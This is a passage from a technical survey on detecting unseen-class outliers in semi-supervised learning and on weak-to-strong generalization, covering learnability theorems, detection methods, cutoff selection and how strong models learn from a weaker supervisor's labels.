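If the seen classes are animals, removing trucks from the unlabeled pool requires a detector that can tell trucks from animals without any labeled trucks to learn from. No algorithm can do this for every kind of outlier, but it is possible when the outliers are far enough from the seen classes. It is easier when the unlabeled pool contains the same kind of outliers that the detector must recognise.

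### When seen and unseen classes overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define the problem as follows. A learner trains only on examples of seen classes. It then faces a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ of the inputs are outliers, and for each input it has to name a seen class or answer "outlier". If a classifier $h$ has error $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ on inliers and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ on outliers, its error on the mixture is

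$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\, R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is learnable for a family of problems if one algorithm, for every problem in the family and every $\alpha$, gets as close as we like to the lowest error any permitted classifier can reach, given enough examples.

Suppose each input is a single number. Inliers are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and outliers between 8 and 18. A fifth of each group falls between 8 and 10, where nothing distinguishes them. Even somebody who knows both distributions has to decide what to do with that stretch, and the right decision depends on how common outliers are:

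| Share of outliers | Error if 8–10 counts as inlier | Error if 8–10 counts as outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

A learner trained only on inliers has no information about the share, so it has to use the same rule for all three rows. That rule's error will be far above the best possible in the first row, the last row or both, however many inliers the learner is trained on.

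The general proof uses the same idea. The error of a fixed rule is a straight line in $\alpha$, so an algorithm can match the best possible error only if that is a straight line too:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha) \inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

In the example, accepting every input makes no errors on inliers and rejecting every input makes none on outliers, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side is 0.2 times the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable whenever the inlier and outlier distributions overlap and the permitted classifiers can reach zero error on each group separately.

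AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers, but a longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves impossibility for it too. The obstacle here is that the learner doesn't know where the outliers are. They might instead lie between −8 and 2, which would make the inliers between 0 and 2 the suspicious ones. The best ranking for the upper outliers gives an AUROC of 98% on them but can give 88% or less on the lower ones. Treating both edges as equally suspicious gives 96% on either.

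Two photographs rarely match pixel for pixel, but they can still have the same features in a network, and most detectors work on those features. If a network trained on six species gives a wolf and a dog the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. The earlier objection to feature-based detectors applies only to such scores, and a detector with other features might still separate the two animals.

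### Conditions that make detection possible

Detection can fail even when the inlier and outlier distributions don't overlap. Suppose a learner's examples lie between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10. The gap could contain rare inliers or outliers. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail in this situation for classifiers of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that removing the limit on complexity doesn't help, and neither does letting the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem.

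Stronger conditions do make detection learnable:

- Every outlier lies at least some fixed distance from every possible inlier. A detector can then accept whatever is close to a labeled example, and with enough examples it will have covered all the inliers.
- The inliers or the outliers have a smooth density, with no abrupt jumps, and the two groups don't overlap. This result is Garov and Chaudhuri's.
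- The number of possible inputs is finite, the groups don't overlap and the network is large enough.

Digital photographs meet the condition of finitely many inputs, but the number of possible images is huge. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows $256^{3072}$ images. A guarantee that holds once the examples cover the possible images therefore has little practical value.

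Distance from the inliers is the more useful condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for far outliers, which are images that differ from the inliers in style as well as class. Near outliers may overlap with the inliers, and Fang and colleagues leave open when these can be detected. A CIFAR-10 truck has a different label from the animals but the same style, so neither conclusion clearly covers it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties.

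### What outliers in the pool add

These theorems assume that the learner meets no outliers before the test. In open-set semi-supervised learning it does meet them, though unmarked. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use such a pool in a method called SAL (Separate And Learn):

1. Train a classifier on the labeled data and compute its average gradient there.
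2. For each unlabeled input, compute the gradient that training on its predicted label would produce, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these differences are largest overall.
4. Score each input by the squared length of its difference along $v$, and mark high scorers as candidate outliers. The cutoff is a score that, for example, 95% of labeled inputs fall below.
5. Train a two-way classifier to separate the labeled inputs from the candidates.

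With two parameters, a truck might have a difference of $(3, 4)$, and two cats might have differences of $(0.4, -0.2)$ and $(-0.1, 0.3)$. The direction $v$ is then almost exactly $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the truck scores about 25 and both cats score below 0.04.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on the errors of the filter and of the final detector. With enough data, the detector's error approaches the lowest that a detector of its type can reach, though this may still be above zero if seen and unseen classes overlap. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and the parameters are bounded, which is plausible for many networks, and that the classifier can fit the seen classes almost perfectly. It also assumes that the average gradient on the pool differs from the average on inliers by more than roughly $\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the share of outliers. When photographs of textures made up half of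 the pool, Du and colleagues measured a difference of 2.49, above the required 0.71.

The number of labels needed is a bigger problem for semi-supervised learning, because it grows with the number of parameters. The experiments used 25,000 labeled images, while the six-species tests used 24 to 2,400.

The filter can be fairly inaccurate. When textures made up 10% of a pool of CIFAR-100 images, it missed 30% of the textures and wrongly marked 3.7% of the inliers as outliers. In a pool of 1,000 images, it would mark 70 textures and 33 inliers. Even so, a detector trained on images marked this way accepted only 5.7% of new texture photographs at a cutoff that kept 95% of the inliers.

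Outliers that the classifier mislabels with high confidence are harder to detect. The gradient for a predicted label shrinks as confidence rises, so a truck labeled as a horse with 0.99 confidence has a gradient close to zero, and the filter will probably miss it. The final detector may still catch it if the filter found similar trucks. But if the classifier is confident that nearly every wolf is a dog, the filter may mark too few wolves for the detector to learn from.

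### Outliers in the pool and outliers met later

The guarantee covers outliers from the same distribution as those in the pool. Du and colleagues also tested SAL on other kinds, using a pool whose outliers came from a large, varied collection of random images. The table gives the share of outliers that passed a cutoff keeping 95% of CIFAR-10 inliers. KNN+, which measures the distance to the nearest labeled images, was the best of the methods that used no pool:

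| Outliers in the test | KNN+, no pool | SAL, other outliers in the pool | SAL, same kind in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| Places | 24.7% | 14.8% | 2.6% |
| Scenes, cropped | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Scenes, resized | 11.2% | 3.5% | 0.01% |
| Textures | 9.7% | 11.6% | 0.9% |

Detection was nearly perfect when the pool contained the same kind of outlier. When it contained other outliers, SAL beat KNN+ on three collections and lost on two. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks in the middle column trained for half as many epochs and KNN+ had twice as many labels. But the pattern fits Fan and colleagues' result for pseudo-negative mining, which helped almost only when the pool contained the vehicles.

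Removing unseen-class inputs from the unlabeled pool is easier than rejecting them once the classifier is in use, because the detector can learn from the inputs it must reject. Removal still gets harder when the unseen classes resemble the seen ones. When CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers in both the pool and the test, 24.5% of them passed SAL's cutoff. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes were seen and the other half unseen, 29.7% passed. The corresponding AUROCs, 95.6% and 93.1%, give a more favourable impression.

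### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

Detection of unseen-class inputs might improve simply because classifiers become more accurate. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained three methods on standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between seen-class accuracy and the AUROC for unseen classes. Some of this correlation probably reflects the benchmarks, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from other digits.

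The ImageNet test by Vaze and colleagues is stronger evidence because it used the same seen and unseen classes for every model. The correlation between accuracy on seen classes and detection of unseen ones was 0.88 when the unseen classes were similar to the seen ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. They also improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger image alterations and other standard techniques, and used its largest logit as the score for detecting unseen classes. This method beat the best published methods on four of six benchmarks.

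Calibration has been proposed as the reason more accurate classifiers are better at recognising unseen-class inputs, since their confidence is usually a better indicator of when they may be wrong. This explanation is weak for unseen classes because calibration, as in CaliMatch, concerns only the seen ones.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested the link between accuracy and outlier detection in 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Each version was tested with 21 detectors and eight collections of outliers. Up to 76% accuracy, the level of the ordinary network, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that it fell slightly (−0.08), and over the whole range there was almost no correlation (0.04). Techniques that raise accuracy by blending training images seem to compress the features,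 which brings inliers and outliers closer together.

A classifier trained on a few labels per species is probably on the rising part of this curve, so making it more accurate should usually help detection. Training on mislabeled outliers is an exception. In Saito and colleagues' tests, FixMatch slightly improved accuracy on the six species but lowered the AUROC.

Krumpl and colleagues also reported results separately for inliers that each network classified correctly and those it misclassified. With softmax confidence as the score, the average AUROC against outliers was 90.7% for correctly classified inliers but only 67.7% for misclassified ones. So difficult inliers, such as the oddly posed cat, are the hardest to keep, although they may be among the most useful. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% on both groups. Difficult inliers are therefore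 rejected too often partly because of the score used, and a different score can reduce the problem.

### Choosing a cutoff without outliers

A detector also needs a cutoff, and a labeled validation set normally contains no outliers with which to choose one. The usual solution is to fix the share of inliers that the detector may reject. If $s(x)$ is the outlier score and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are held-out inliers, the rule, which *DSDE* (2024) gives in an equivalent form, is

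$$\lambda = \inf\Big\{ t : \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(s(x_i) \le t\big) \ge 0.95 \Big\}$$

This rejects about 5% of inliers, provided that the held-out inliers are representative. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to set the cutoff so that the share of rejected inliers stays below a limit with a chosen probability. For a 5% limit and 95% probability, that takes at least 59 held-out inliers, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. With exactly 59, the cutoff has to be the highest score among them. Ten labels for each of six species make 60 labeled examples, so holding out 59 would leave only one for training.

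This procedure does not control how many outliers pass. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that inliers are enough to set the rate of wrongly rejected inliers, but balancing that rate against missed outliers requires outlier data. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that cutoffs that keep 95% of inliers let through 60% to 96% of outliers on the OpenOOD benchmark.

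A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every unseen-class input (outlier) at the chosen cutoff. Suppose detector A gives 90% of outliers a higher outlier score than any inlier, and the other 10% a lower score than any inlier. Detector B scores 10% of inliers above every outlier and the remaining inliers below every outlier. Both have an AUROC of 90%, but with a cutoff that keeps 95% of inliers, A lets through 10% of outliers and B lets through all of them. B would catch every outlier if the cutoff kept 90% of inliers instead, but someone using a validation set without outliers would have no reason to make that change.

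The unlabeled pool can help estimate how many outliers it contains. If a cutoff rejects 5% of held-out inliers but 40% of the pool, at least 37% of the pool must be outliers, assuming the held-out inliers resemble those in the pool. The true share may be higher, because the cutoff does not distinguish outliers that pass from accepted inliers. Otsu's method uses the pool to set the cutoff, but it is unreliable when outliers are rare.

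Another option is to hide a seen class, say dogs, train on the other five species and choose the cutoff that best separates the dogs from them. *OOD-SEG* (2024), a method for labeling the regions of an image, chooses its cutoff by cross-validation when real outliers are missing. However, a cutoff that works for dogs may be too strict for trucks and too loose for wolves. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead have an expert label some inputs as they arrive, and use those labels to update the cutoff. In their tests this kept the share of missed outliers to at most 5%, but it requires the labels that the other methods are designed to avoid.

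### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from captioned images to place matching images and texts close together. A detector can compare a photograph with the names of the six species and treat a poor match with all of them as a sign of an outlier, without needing any labeled photographs. MCM does this, and NegLabel also compares the photograph with many words, perhaps including "truck", that are not among the seen classes.

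*OODD* (2025) adds a dictionary that it updates during testing. It reports these results with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as seen. Each cell gives the share of outliers that pass when the cutoff keeps 95% of inliers, then the AUROC:

| Outliers | MCM | NegLabel | NegLabel with *OODD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.9%, 94.6% | 1.9%, 99.5% | 0.9%, 99.8% |
| SUN | 37.6%, 92.6% | 20.5%, 95.5% | 12.9%, 97.2% |
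| Places | 44.7%, 89.8% | 35.6%, 91.6% | 30.7%, 92.5% |
| Textures | 57.8%, 86.1% | 43.6%, 90.2% | 30.7%, 94.5% |

MCM's first result is another case where AUROC is high even though nearly a third of the outliers pass. The extra words nearly eliminate these misses for iNaturalist's plants, but not for places or textures.

The advantage of these models also depends on how familiar the images are. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP was generally stronger on far outliers, while an ordinary classifier could do well on near ones. CLIP without further training did very poorly on near outliers in an unfamiliar domain. When the seen classes were texture images, a small network trained on them did much better.

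Classes treated as unseen often appeared in the pretraining data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that CLIP's training data included samples or categories that the tests use as outliers. It recommends testing on specialised material, such as pathology slides and satellite images. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2021, when they found that a model that didn't fit their trend had been trained on categories from the "unseen" set.

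*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) argues that CLIP detects anomalies well mainly because it generalises, not because it has memorised test images. That may be right, but a model can learn to recognise trucks from captioned images without memorising any particular photograph, and those captions are something close to labeled examples. This helps with everyday photographs, where the outliers will mostly be familiar objects too. It is much less likely to help a biologist studying a new tissue, where an unknown cell type has no name and no captions.

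## Strong models trained on labels from outside a weak supervisor's competence

The classifiers described so far label their own training data, but a similar problem arises when a small model, called the weak supervisor, labels data for a larger, more capable one. Some questions will be too hard for the supervisor, and it can label them as confidently as an animal classifier labels a truck. Unlike the truck, which fits none of the six animal labels, a hard question usually has a correct answer that the larger model could learn to give. A filter that rejects everything outside the supervisor's competence may therefore remove what the larger model is meant to learn.

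### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
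3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

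The models were GPT-4 and smaller models from the same family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. It was only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer.

Burns and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that a large pretrained model already represents most of what a task requires, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task it is. The gains also depend on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In one test, they gave the supervisor a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake, and the student hardly improved on the supervisor.

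To discourage such copying, they added a confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = H\big((1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f_t(x),\; f(x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability that a proposed answer is right, and $f(x)$ is the student's. The hardened prediction $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. For the largest students, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor assigns a wrong answer a 0.70 probability of being right and the student assigns it 0.10. With $t = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.175$, so the student can still classify the answer as wrong.

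With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Like FixMatch, it trains a model towards its own hardened predictions, so it can reinforce the student's mistakes (confirmation bias). Unlike FixMatch, it doesn't use its threshold to exclude examples. Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ so that half of each batch lies above it, because half of the answers in their data were right.

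### Easy, hard and unanswerable questions

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Of these, 600 are easy, 300 are hard and 100 are unanswerable, because none of the options is right. The supervisor gets 95% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, little better than guessing. Its confidence passes a threshold on 90% of the easy questions and on 30% of both other kinds. Among the labels that pass, 98% are right on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. The student could then train on any of these sets:

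| Training set | Easy | Hard | Unanswerable | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 300 | 100 | 66% |
| Confident labels only | 540 | 90 | 30 | 86% |
| Unanswerable questions removed | 600 | 300 | 0 | 73% |
| The same, with new labels on hard questions, 80% of them right | 600 | 300 | 0 | 90% |

The confidence threshold gives cleaner labels but discards 210 of the 300 hard questions. Only 54 of those 210 had a correct label, about as many as guessing would give, so the student loses few useful labels. However, it also loses questions that would be valuable with better labels, as the last row shows. An unanswerable question has no correct label among the four options, so it is right to remove it.

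The task format can remove this difference. Burns and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into pairs of a question and one proposed answer, which the model had to mark as right or wrong. In that format, every pair made from an unanswerable question has the correct label "wrong", just as "not a horse" is a correct label for a truck. Their data did not test this, because every multiple-choice question in it had a right answer.

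They did test confidence thresholds, by training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class with the most confident weak labels. This helped when about 60% of all the weak labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, even though the supervisors' confidence was mostly well calibrated. This is possibly because, once the labels are fairly good, cleaner ones no longer make up for a smaller and easier training set.

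Their tests with correct labels support this. Students trained only on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, for a fixed number of examples, including harder ones generally raised accuracy. Large models trained only on easy examples still often did well, so the loss in accuracy from leaving out hard ones varies.

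### Learning about inputs without labels

When a supervisor leaves some inputs unlabeled, the student loses less if it can infer more from the labeled ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor's labels on the inputs that the supervisor labeled. In coverage expansion, the student does well on inputs that the supervisor left unlabeled and that were not used in training.

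Their argument uses neighbours, such as paraphrases of a film review. Suppose the student misclassifies a group of unlabeled reviews. If it usually treats a review and its paraphrases alike, it will misclassify many of the paraphrases too. If a good share of those misclassified paraphrases have correct weak labels, the student will disagree with labels it was trained on. A student that fits its training labels well therefore can't be wrong about many of the unlabeled reviews.

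The condition that makes this work is called expansion. Let $B$ be the unlabeled inputs of one class, $A$ the correctly labeled inputs of the same class, and $\mathcal{N}(U)$ the neighbours of a group $U$. The data satisfies $(c, q)$-expansion if every group $U$ in $B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$ also satisfies

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\, P(U \mid B)$$

With $c = 0.75$, a group that makes up 20% of the unlabeled inputs must have neighbours among more than 15% of the correctly labeled ones. The proof requires this only for groups of mistakes that the student's type of model could make. It also requires a matching condition linking the student's correct predictions to the wrongly labeled inputs.

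Let $\alpha$ now be the share of the class's weak labels that are wrong, $e$ the rate at which the student disagrees with those labels, and $\rho$ the share of unlabeled inputs for which the student classifies some neighbour differently. The student's error on the unlabeled inputs is then at most

$$\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Big)\rho + \max\Big(q,\; \frac{e - c\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\Big)$$

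provided that $\alpha$ is below one half and $e + \rho < c\,(1 - q - \alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $e = 0.12$, $\rho = 0.02$ and $q = 0.01$, the bound is 10% if $c$ is 0.75 but 65% if $c$ is 0.2. Fewer links between labeled and unlabeled inputs quickly make the guarantee useless.

An isolated group has no such links. Suppose the supervisor labels only English reviews and the pool also contains Finnish ones. If the paraphrases of a Finnish review are all in Finnish, none of its neighbours has a label, so $c$ is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. An unseen class is worse off. If the supervisor has no label "truck", every label it gives a truck is wrong, so $\alpha$ is 1 and unlabeled trucks have no correctly labeled trucks near them. A hard question can still benefit if it resembles easier questions that the supervisor answers correctly.

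Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's features. These are the worst results of five runs:

| True class | Wrong weak labels | Student's error on labeled reviews | Student's error on unlabeled reviews |
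|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Coverage expansion occurred for both classes, since the student's error on unlabeled reviews was below the 50% expected from guessing. The student corrected its supervisor only on negative reviews. The bounds for unlabeled reviews, 37% and 33%, were above the actual errors, as valid bounds must be, but Lang and colleagues had to estimate expansion with a heuristic because finding the worst group is intractable. They also point out that a student that only counts words could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly and learn nothing about the other reviews. How well a student labels those reviews therefore depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

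### Inputs with both easy and hard features

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a simpler condition, overlap density, which is the share of inputs that contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a hard one that only the student can use. For example, a physics question might contain a telltale word as well as a calculation that leads to the same answer. The supervisor labels the question correctly from the word, and the student can use that label to learn the calculation. The student can then answer questions that lack the word.

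On this account, the student gains little from the supervisor's labels on questions with only a hard pattern, because those labels are too often wrong. The questions worth keeping have both an easy and a hard pattern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where a large enough share of such inputs is essential.

Shin and colleagues find these inputs in two steps:

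1. They sort the pool by the supervisor's confidence and look for the point where the values change most clearly. Inputs below it count as hard-only.
2. They compare each remaining input's features with those of the hard-only inputs, using the largest absolute inner product as a score. A second cutoff, found in the same way, separates inputs with both patterns from easy-only ones.

Suppose each input has two features, the first measuring the easy pattern and the second the hard one. A hard-only input might be $(0, 2)$, an easy-only input $(2, 0)$, and an input with both patterns $(2, 1)$. The hard-only input has an inner product of 0 with the easy-only input and 2 with the input that has both patterns.

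The first step works only if the supervisor has low confidence on inputs outside its competence. This always holds in Shin and colleagues' theoretical model, because a hard-only input gives the supervisor no useful information and its confidence falls to 50%. A real supervisor can be confident about such an input, and the first step then misses it. If the supervisor had low confidence on unanswerable questions, the method would count them as hard-only and then favour other questions that resemble them.

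Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters as supervisor and a Llama 3 model of 8 billion as student. They used their detector to build training sets with different shares of overlap inputs. The student's lead over its supervisor generally grew with that share. In the best cases, the student approached the ceiling, but with too few overlap inputs or too noisy a detector, it could do worse than its supervisor. In a simulation with known input types, most of the improvement came on hard-only inputs, as the theory predicts.

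### Choosing which weak labels to use

More recent methods train a separate predictor to decide where to rely on the supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025), a different group from the one behind the expansion theorem, train a classifier to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the student can answer a question without help. They train this classifier on questions with correct labels from another dataset. If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

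They used Qwen models with 1.8 billion parameters for the supervisor and 14 billion for the student. The P(IK) classifier learned from ARC, a set of school science questions. The other three datasets cover science (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning about a passage (CosmosQA). The figures are PGRs:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
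| Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Weak labels and extra training on ARC, without selection | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The method uses correct ARC labels that ordinary weak-to-strong training doesn't have, and the third row isolates the effect of this extra training. It alone produced about three quarters of the improvement on SciQ and two thirds on BoolQ, so selecting labels contributed less on those datasets than the first and last rows suggest. On CosmosQA, selection and the adjusted labels account for most of the improvement.

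P(IK) also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Its AUROC for separating questions the student could answer from those it couldn't was 92% on SciQ when the classifier trained on SciQ and 89% when it trained on ARC. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC fell from 69% to 48%, no better than guessing. The method also never leaves a question out, so an unanswerable one with a low P(IK) would still get a weak label.

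In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small network, called a trust function, to predict whether the supervisor's answer is right. The network reads the supervisor's internal activations after the supervisor has answered. They train it on questions with known answers, then use it to score the supervisor's labels on other datasets. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels.

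They compared this with other ways of choosing the same number of examples. The table gives accuracies for knowledge questions, averaged over five datasets, and for chess puzzles. The OLMo2 models have 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models 0.6 billion and 14 billion:

| Labels used for training | Knowledge, OLMo2 | Knowledge, Qwen3 | Chess, OLMo2 | Chess, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
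| None | 73.8% | 79.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Weak labels with high confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Weak labels with high trust | 80.9% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% | 54.5% | 39.9% |

Selecting labels by high confidence was little better than selecting them at random in the first column and slightly worse in both Qwen3 columns. Selecting by high trust did better everywhere, and on the knowledge questions it did as well as correct labels. On competition mathematics, its advantage over random selection was smaller, at 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

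The Qwen3 chess result seems to contradict the worry about discarding hard inputs. The trust function favoured easy puzzles, yet the student did better than it did when trained on randomly selected puzzles with correct labels. Easiness wasn't the reason, since the largest student reached only 35.9% accuracy when Uzunoğlu and colleagues used random puzzles of the same difficulty. Its accuracy was 43.6% when they kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the few labels that disagreed with the official answers. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered most, though it is unclear which of their properties helped.

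The OLMo2 student, however, scored 13 points lower when trained on the trusted labels than on correct ones, and the filter may have removed puzzles that this student needed. The accuracies also average over easy and hard test puzzles, so they could hide the kind of weakness on hard puzzles that Burns and colleagues found.

Trust functions need labeled data in the same format as the data they are used on. They worked when trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and used on another, but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Getting clean labels can also mean discarding most of the data. In a test that used a small labeled sample to choose a cutoff limiting wrong labels to 10%, the cutoff kept only 16% of the pool.

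### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In most of these tests, the supervisor learned from the same kind of data that it later labeled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had the supervisor label a different kind of data. They trained an older image network, AlexNet, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. They then trained a much stronger network on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger network did worse than AlexNet.

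Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much to rely on each. With $f_{w_i}(x)$ the prediction of supervisor $i$, the student's target is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i\, f_{w_i}(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i = 1$$

Suppose three supervisors assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to the correct class. With equal weights, the target for that class is 0.40. If the weights change to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the target rises to 0.75.

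Training starts with equal weights for all supervisors and uses only the images on which they all agree. Without this first stage, a supervisor could gain weight just because its labels happen to resemble the untrained student's predictions. Training then uses all the images and alternates between adjusting the weights and the student to bring the combined labels and the student's predictions closer together. The best supervisor usually ended up with the largest weight, even though the process uses no ground-truth labels.

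Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on pictures from new wildlife cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods:

| Images | Supervisor | Student of one supervisor | RAVEN with three supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, no change in data | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

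A student trained by a single supervisor recovered about 61% of the gap on ImageNet but averaged only 2% across the three datasets with a distribution shift. The confidence loss raised that average to 3%, and RAVEN raised it to 16%. The gains on text varied more. With Llama models, RAVEN recovered 75% of the gap on product reviews by new reviewers. On medical exam questions from another country, it recovered 19% with a 70-billion-parameter student, compared with 17.5% for ordinary training.

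In one of their ablations, which weighted the supervisors equally, training only on images on which all supervisors agreed gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.8% for training on all images. Filtering by agreement therefore made little difference, while adjusting the supervisors' weights raised accuracy to 52.0%.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a subtler change, in how common a minority group is, such as pictures of cows in deserts and camels in pastures. They proved, for a simplified regression model, that a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's labeled data and in the pool. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve on its supervisor however large the pool is, and its advantage tends to shrink with the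 square of the difference.

Their remedy is to train the student on the weak labels and then retrain it on the data it predicts most confidently. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models on image collections with such imbalances. A confidence threshold thus seems more useful when applied to the student's predictions than to the supervisor's, probably because the student's are more reliable once it has learned something the supervisor missed.

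### Which open-set methods carry over

Several methods from open-set learning have close counterparts in these experiments. Confidence thresholds on the supervisor's labels helped little unless the labels were poor. Selecting examples by agreement between models gave mixed results. Jeon and colleagues' ablation is one test of this. In another, Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected questions on which two supervisors agreed, which raised the OLMo2 student's accuracy on knowledge questions to 76.7% but lowered the Qwen3 student's to 85.1%. P(IK) and trust functions resemble the detectors used to remove unseen-class inputs, but they learn from right and wrong answers and predict correctness rather than whether an input belongs to a seen class.

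FixMatch and OpenMatch rely on a model making consistent predictions across altered copies of an input. Burns and colleagues tried this with rephrased questions on a few language tasks, and it did not help. There is little evidence on weighting. RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for all inputs, and a version with separate weights for each input did worse. DS3L judges weights by the loss on correct labels, so using it here would require correct labels for the questions that the supervisor can't answer reliably.

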